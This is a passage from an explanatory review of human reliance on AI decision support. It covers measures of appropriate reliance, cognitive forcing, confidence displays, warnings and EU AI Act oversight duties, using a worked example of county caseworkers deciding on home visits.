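The best policy is to follow the system when the file is full and the caseworker when it is thin. This gets 28 + 6 = 34 of the disagreements right. Adding the 50 files that both got right makes 84. Always following the system gets 80 right. Guo and colleagues call 84 the *rational benchmark* and 80 the *rational baseline*, which is the higher of the scores from always following the system and always following the person.

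The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which someone follows the system. The best policy's level is 80 percent (32 of 40), and the caseworker's is 60 percent (24 of 40). By this definition, the caseworker under-relies on the system, despite following most of its wrong advice.

To find out how much this costs, Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do at the caseworker's own level. With only 24 disagreements in which to follow the system, the ideal decision-maker would choose files that are full and expect 21 of them to be right. Keeping the caseworker's answer would be right in 1 of the other 8 full files and 6 of the 8 thin ones. That makes 28 disagreements, or 78 files in total. The caseworker's shortfall then has two parts:

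loss from misplaced reliance = 84 − 78 = 6 files

loss from failing to tell good advice from bad = 78 − 72 = 6 files

Guo and colleagues divide both figures by 84 − 80 = 4, the most that combining the two sources could add to the better one. This lets them compare experiments with different tasks. They also use payoffs to measure losses, so a county could count missing a person in need as several times worse than making a wasted visit.

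The two losses need different remedies. Following all the advice would raise the caseworker's accuracy to 80 percent. Getting from 80 to 84 requires knowing when the advice is likely to be wrong, which is possible here only because the system's errors cluster in thin files. Schemmer and colleagues make the same distinction. If errors are purely random, the best policy is to always follow the person or the system, whichever is more accurate, and checking individual cases helps only when errors have a pattern people can recognise.

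Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way:

- In a test with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding out whether people and AI do better together.
- In a test with questions from a law school entrance exam, the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this cost them little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.
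- In a test on predicting rearrest, some people answered before seeing the advice and others saw it immediately. Both groups performed about equally well, but those who answered first had a reliance level closer to the ideal. They were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

The rearrest result supports the worry that the two-step design changes the behaviour it measures.

These estimates probably overstate how much people could have improved. Each hotel review or exam question is different, so there are no repeated cases from which to calculate the chance that the advice is right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same answers used to score it, which is close to giving it hindsight. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, so the general pattern is more reliable than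 the exact size of the losses.

The method also can't separate someone who misjudges the system from someone who misjudges their own ability. And it assumes a choice between two answers, while a caseworker who thinks a person has a 10 percent chance of needing help, and then sees a score of 30 percent, might settle on 15. For numerical advice, some researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

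Here it is 5/20, or 0.25, so the caseworker moved a quarter of the way towards the system. Like agreement, this figure doesn't show whether moving was a good idea.

### Three views and no standard

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. The experiments defined it in three ways. Ten used the "traditional" view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten used the "appropriateness" view, from Schemmer and colleagues, which also requires that the person initially disagreed with the advice. Two used the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

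The table applies all three to the caseworker's 100 files.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Files | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate | Appropriate | Beneficial over-reliance |
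| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate | Appropriate | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The same 18 files count as "appropriate" in two views and as "over-reliance" in the third, although "beneficial" softens that label. The caseworker's over-reliance rate is 16/20, or 80 percent, in the traditional view and 6/10, or 60 percent, in the appropriateness view. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 6/40, or 15 percent. A reader comparing over-reliance rates from three papers could conclude that people behaved differently when the papers had only calculated the rates differently.

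Many studies report several measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), for example, uses agreement, switching, accuracy after initial disagreement, the two rates from Schemmer and colleagues, and trust questionnaires. Reporting several measures is sensible when there is no standard, because readers can find the figures they need. Publishing the number of cases in each row of the table would be better still, because readers could then calculate every measure themselves.

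Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly online workers, and nearly half set tasks that had little to do with the participants' expertise. Seven used simulated AI, and twenty used the two-step design. Most measured single sessions, so they show little about how reliance develops over months of use. Raees and Papangelis included only studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, which excludes those that report accuracy alone. Clinical trials have tested doctors, but usually by counting correct diagnoses. The most detailed measures therefore come mainly from novices, and it is unclear whether professionals would show the same patterns.

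### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have extended the idea of calibrated trust too far. They use "bidirectional alignment" to mean that people and AI systems work out goals and uncertainties together, instead of a person accepting or rejecting the system's answer.

In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Because the hiker followed correct advice, a standard experiment would record appropriate reliance. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

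Benk and Sokol conclude that calibrated trust suits "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as success. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or change. Advice can even change what people want, which changes the standard for judging the advice. They make the same objection to Guo's method, which requires known payoffs and an ideal answer.

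The hiking example is weaker than it looks because Lee and See's full definition of trust concerns whether something will help a person achieve their *goals*. A hiker who wants to get home safely should have little trust in a tool that only measures distance, so the hiker's trust was badly calibrated by this definition. The fault lies in measuring correctness by path length when the goal was safety, which is another case of the proxy problem.

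The argument is stronger when there is no agreed goal to measure against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. A county with too few nurses, for example, may have to decide whether to send them to the sickest people or to those a visit would help most. Checking whether caseworkers follow the system correctly can't settle that question, because someone has to choose the goal before anyone can calculate over-reliance.

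Benk and Sokol present no experiment showing that a focus on trust leads to worse decisions, so "hinders" in their title goes further than their evidence. They accept that trust remains relevant and that judging the quality of a decision process is hard. Many uses of decision support also fall between their two categories. The county may be uncertain whether a villager needs help at home, but an assessor can visit and find out, and the county makes thousands of these decisions. Measuring reliance is still worthwhile there, provided the county treats the assessor's finding as the correct answer.

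### Where the right answer comes from

Every measure of appropriate reliance depends on knowing which answers are right. Experimenters can choose tasks where they know this. In Schemmer's experiment, for example, they knew which hotel reviews were fake because paid writers had invented them. An organisation that studies its own staff usually has only its records to check against, and those may be wrong.

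Suppose the system advises "no visit" for 40 villagers, and two caseworkers, one careful and one compliant, each initially think all 40 should be visited. Nobody has referred these villagers, so the records list them all as not in need. Assessors later visit and find that 30 need help. The careful caseworker keeps "visit" for 24 of those 30 and switches to "no visit" for 8 of the other 10. The compliant caseworker switches to "no visit" for all 40.

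| | Judged by the records | Judged by the assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: switches to correct advice | 14 of 40 (35%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Careful: keeps a correct answer | No such cases | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Compliant: switches to correct advice | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Compliant: keeps a correct answer | No such cases | 0 of 30 (0%) |

In the records, the compliant caseworker appears to rely on the system perfectly, while the careful one appears to reject good advice. But the compliant caseworker has left 30 people without help, and the careful one has left 6. If the county based its feedback on these records, it would teach its staff to agree with the system's bias.

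Guo's method would not prevent this, because measuring reliance more precisely does not correct errors in the records. If the records are treated as the truth, the ideal decision-maker would also follow the system in all 40 cases, and the careful caseworker's 26 refusals would count as a loss from misplaced reliance.

The county therefore needs assessors to check some of the cases it uses to measure reliance. In the 100-file example, the caseworker was right and the system wrong in 10 cases, and the caseworker kept the correct answer in 4 of them. An estimate from so few cases has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 96 such cases. These make up a tenth of all files and a quarter of disagreements, so the county would have to collect about 960 files and send assessors to the 384 people on whom the caseworker and the system disagreed. It should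 also assess a random sample of the people on whom they agreed, because otherwise it would never find the errors they share.

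## What helps people rely on a system only when it is right?

After assessors find which recommendations were wrong, the county still has to get its caseworkers to reject wrong recommendations and follow the rest. Researchers have tried changing what people see, what they know beforehand and when the advice appears. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven interventions made reliance more appropriate, five made it less appropriate and six had no explicit effect.

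### Explanations

An explanation gives people something to check, but checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats the choice to check as weighing that effort against the benefits. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots.

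Two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fit this account. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations protected people best against wrong suggestions, followed by partial explanations and then no explanation. In both tasks, a careful person can confirm the answer from what is on the screen.

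A caseworker usually can't tell from an explanation whether a recommendation is right. The system might explain a "no visit" recommendation by listing a woman's few prescriptions, lack of hospital stays and lack of a referral. All of that is true, but the caseworker still has to visit her to find out whether she needs help. The explanation may even make the wrong advice more convincing. In the trial by Jabbour's team, biased advice made doctors less accurate, and explanations restored at most a small part of the lost accuracy.

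### Answering before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. People answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 online workers in the analysis looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

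| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the questions with wrong advice, although people still did much worse on them than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that accuracy on questions with correct advice fell from about 72 to 67 percent, so people had also become less willing to follow good advice. If forcing always raised accuracy by 19 points on questions with wrong advice and lowered it by 5 points on questions with correct advice, it would improve overall accuracy only when more than 5/(19 + 5), or about 21 percent, of the advice was wrong. This estimate is rough and comes from one task,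 but it suggests that forcing could reduce accuracy when a system rarely errs.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer answering first. But answering first has the practical advantage of recording the unaided answers that a county needs to measure reliance. A 30-second wait would add more than eight hours of staff time for every 1,000 files.

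People found the forcing designs more complex. The more they trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so a manager who picks the design that staff prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct choices from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy such work. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* cites a later study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. This was particularly true of people who enjoy demanding mental work less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can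 overload people and make their work worse.

### Displayed confidence

If a system's confidence is well calibrated, people can follow its recommendations when confidence is high and check them more carefully when it is low. But in the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. A single percentage suits a short answer better than a language model's paragraph, where confidence can vary from one claim to the next.

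Villavicencio and colleagues tested how detailed a display of that uncertainty should be. Their participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with advice from GPT-4o mini. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a map of the argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red where the model's uncertainty was high. Everyone could open links or search the web before answering.

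| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading the words raised agreement by about 6 points whether the answer was right or wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the same shift would raise accuracy by 3 or 4 points, even though people would be no better at spotting errors.

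More worryingly, people who saw the map of steps clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25 percent instead of 34 percent. They agreed with the AI no more often than before, so the display seems to have replaced outside checks, which are the most likely to reveal a fault in the data.

The study compares whole displays, because the researchers calculated the uncertainty differently for each one. Language models are often overconfident, but the researchers left the scores uncorrected to reflect what people see in practice. Better scores might have helped more. However, one participant complained of not understanding "how the certainty was determined", which a better score alone would not fix.

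### A traffic light for doctors

The clearest recent success comes from a second trial by Qazi's team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

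Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it can fail, and a rating of each recommendation, with a coloured light.

Under the trial's registered plan, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and software averages the ratings to set the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. GPT-5.1 also generates the recommendations, so it rates its own advice.

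Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning, including the alternatives considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors who saw the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those.

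The cues probably helped, but the interval runs from a trivial benefit to a large one. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the reminder. Wrong recommendations were also common in the trial, which made a red light more likely to mark a real error. For example, a light might turn red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, 80 percent of red lights mark a real error, but if 5 percent are wrong, only 17 percent of red lights do, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

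#### When all the models share the error

Comparing answers from several models works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and users see a green light when all three agree. If the models' errors are independent, all three will be right on about 51 questions and wrong on about 1. Answers with a green light will then be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

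Now suppose that 10 of each model's 20 errors are the same, because all three models learned from the same faulty literature or are reading the same faulty record. Their other errors are still independent. The light will be green for about 73 questions, and the answer will be wrong for 10 of them, or about 14 percent. Those 10 are the questions where the faulty data mislead every model.

Qazi's trial could not test for this, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A model may easily spot a planted error that it would never make, but approve the kind it does make. If a nurse records a patient's pain as lower than it is and all three models copy the figure, as some models did in Young and Matthews' tests, their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right. To test the light on such cases, a trial would have to use errors that the models made unprompted and check them against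 something outside the record.

### Warnings and training

A warning takes almost no effort to add. In 2026, Vicente and Matute tested several warnings, again using the invented disease and an AI that was always wrong about one kind of image. The table shows how often people misjudged images of that kind.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | With AI advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
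| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | 80 percent of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20 percent of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 volunteers) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (165 volunteers who had AI advice) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |

The first two experiments are encouraging. In the first, people who read about the 20 percent error rate made fewer mistakes than those who read nothing, and did no worse on the images the AI classified correctly. The two ways of stating the same accuracy did not differ significantly in their effects.

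In the third experiment, the general warning from the second had almost no benefit while people were using the AI. Vicente and Matute still credit the warning with protecting people afterwards, because unwarned people differed significantly from a group that had never used the AI, while warned people did not. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. None of the warnings clearly reduced the spread of the bias to ambiguous images.

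These warnings also left out the most useful fact, which was that the AI was wrong about every image of one kind and right about all the others. Its error rate was therefore 100 percent for that kind of image and zero for the rest, not 20 percent for any of them.

Training with feedback can teach people where a system fails by showing them its errors case by case. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used software to find kinds of cases in which people should follow or ignore an AI, then taught these to participants through examples. The lessons made people better at spotting traffic lights in road photographs but did not clearly help them answer exam questions. General training about AI did not stop wrong advice from misleading the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

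Feedback needs cases with known answers, which is its main cost, because the county cannot safely take them from its own records.

### Several answers, or none

A system can also offer a list of possible answers that grows when it is unsure. *Conformal prediction*, the usual method, builds such lists in four steps:

1. Take cases that the model has not seen and whose labels are on file.
2. Note the probability that the model gave to each recorded label.
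3. Find the highest cut-off that at least 90 percent of these probabilities reach.
4. For each new case, list every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If new cases resemble the old ones, the list will contain the recorded label at least about 90 percent of the time. In a 2024 randomised trial by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, people were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. However, someone still has to choose from the list. In a later experiment, Cresswell's team found that the lists could help some groups more than others, and that making them equally reliable for every group widened the difference.

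The county's first model, trained on biased labels, gives townspeople an 18 percent chance of needing help and villagers 12 percent. The method sets the cut-off at 18 percent, so every townsperson gets the list "visit or no visit" and every villager gets only "no visit". The lists contain the recorded answer 94 percent of the time, which meets the method's guarantee. But one villager in five needs a visit that the list rules out, and the caseworker sees no sign of doubt.

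The system could instead withhold advice on cases it handles poorly. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with wildlife photographs that an AI had passed to people because it predicted they would do better. People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had passed the photograph on but did not see its answer. When advice is withheld, people do more work unaided and lose some advice that would have been right.

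*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even forcing designs focus too much on the machine's recommendation. It proposes organising support around the options a person is weighing. That would suit a caseworker choosing between a visit, a phone call and no action, but the paper does not test the proposal.

People designing a rule for withholding advice also need to know where the system is weak. The county's second model is right about real need for 86.4 percent of villagers and 91.1 percent of townspeople, but it appears slightly more accurate for villagers when checked against the records. A rule based on the records would therefore withhold advice in the town and keep giving it in the villages.

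### Telling users what the data leave out

When the labels in a system's training records are biased, confidence scores, lists of possible answers and rules for withholding advice will have the same bias if developers fit them to those records. If the labels are consistently wrong, the model easily learns the error and repeats it with high confidence. Users need information that the confidence score doesn't include, such as what the label measured, whose outcomes are missing and how the system performs for each group in independent checks.

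Facts about groups can change which cases are worth reviewing. Among the people the county's second model does not flag, 49 of 809 townspeople and 96 of 856 villagers need help. Suppose a caseworker reviews all these unflagged cases and overturns half of the wrong "no visit" recommendations and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Errors fixed | Errors added | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 24 or 25 | 38 | 13 or 14 more |
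| Villages | 48 | 38 | 10 fewer |

A caseworker who knows only that the system makes mistakes has no reason to treat the two places differently, and reviewing both adds 3 or 4 errors overall. One who knows that the villages have no doctor, and that the records miss 40 percent of need there, can review the villagers alone and remove 10. (This counts a wasted visit as equal to a missed person. If missing someone is much worse, the county should review both places.)

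*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, 2023) tested the effect of telling people how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The 225 participants judged reviews, satellite images or birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate, both by helping them notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was strong. But Vicente and Matute cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which people still followed an AI's wrong advice after learning about its limitations and possible sources of error.

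A description of where an AI fails is easier to use than a description of its data. People who are told that an AI is wrong about small brown birds know which answers to doubt. If they are told instead that it was trained on doctors' referrals, they still have to work out who is missing from the data, and neither experiment tested whether people can do that. A county could help its caseworkers by adding a note to each villager's file explaining what a missing referral does and does not mean.

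### Article 14 and the limits of human oversight

The EU's AI Act makes awareness of automation bias a legal matter. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also supply each system in a way that enables the people in charge of oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

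- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected performance
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

The rule is stricter for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Like Article 10, these rules are not yet binding.

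Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that people can be aware of a bias without resisting it, and that a provider might treat a notice in the instructions as enough to meet the duty. Vicente and Matute's third experiment supports this concern, because people who had read such a notice followed the wrong advice almost as often as everyone else.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The company that sells the system controls its screen and instructions, but the organisation that uses it controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect automation bias. The Act requires that organisation to assign oversight to competent people, but not to make them aware of the bias. Enforcement will be hard because one bad decision cannot prove automation bias and regulators often don't know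 what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research and hold both parties responsible. They also warn that the seller could comply by encouraging staff to reject too much good advice.

A more basic objection is that human oversight can shift blame without catching errors. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems seem safer than they are and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

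The objection is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the system saw. If a caseworker approves "no visit" for a woman whose need nobody recorded, the file will show that a human made the decision, although nothing in it could have revealed the error. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that people who only check a machine's work may lose the skill they need to check it. It also describes flight-simulator studies in which pilots' error rates were around 55 percent even when the information they needed to catch the fault was available.

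People should still have some power to override a system. The clinicians who reviewed wrong readings of heart tracings rejected most of them, and a caseworker who knows a village may have information that no database holds. Green proposes requiring an institution to justify its use of a system and to show, before adopting it, that the planned oversight works. The county could test its oversight by sending assessors to a sample of people whose cases caseworkers had reviewed, then comparing the errors the review fixed with those it added. If review in the villages failed that test, the county could not cite the caseworker's signature as a safeguard and would have to repair the records or stop using the score there.
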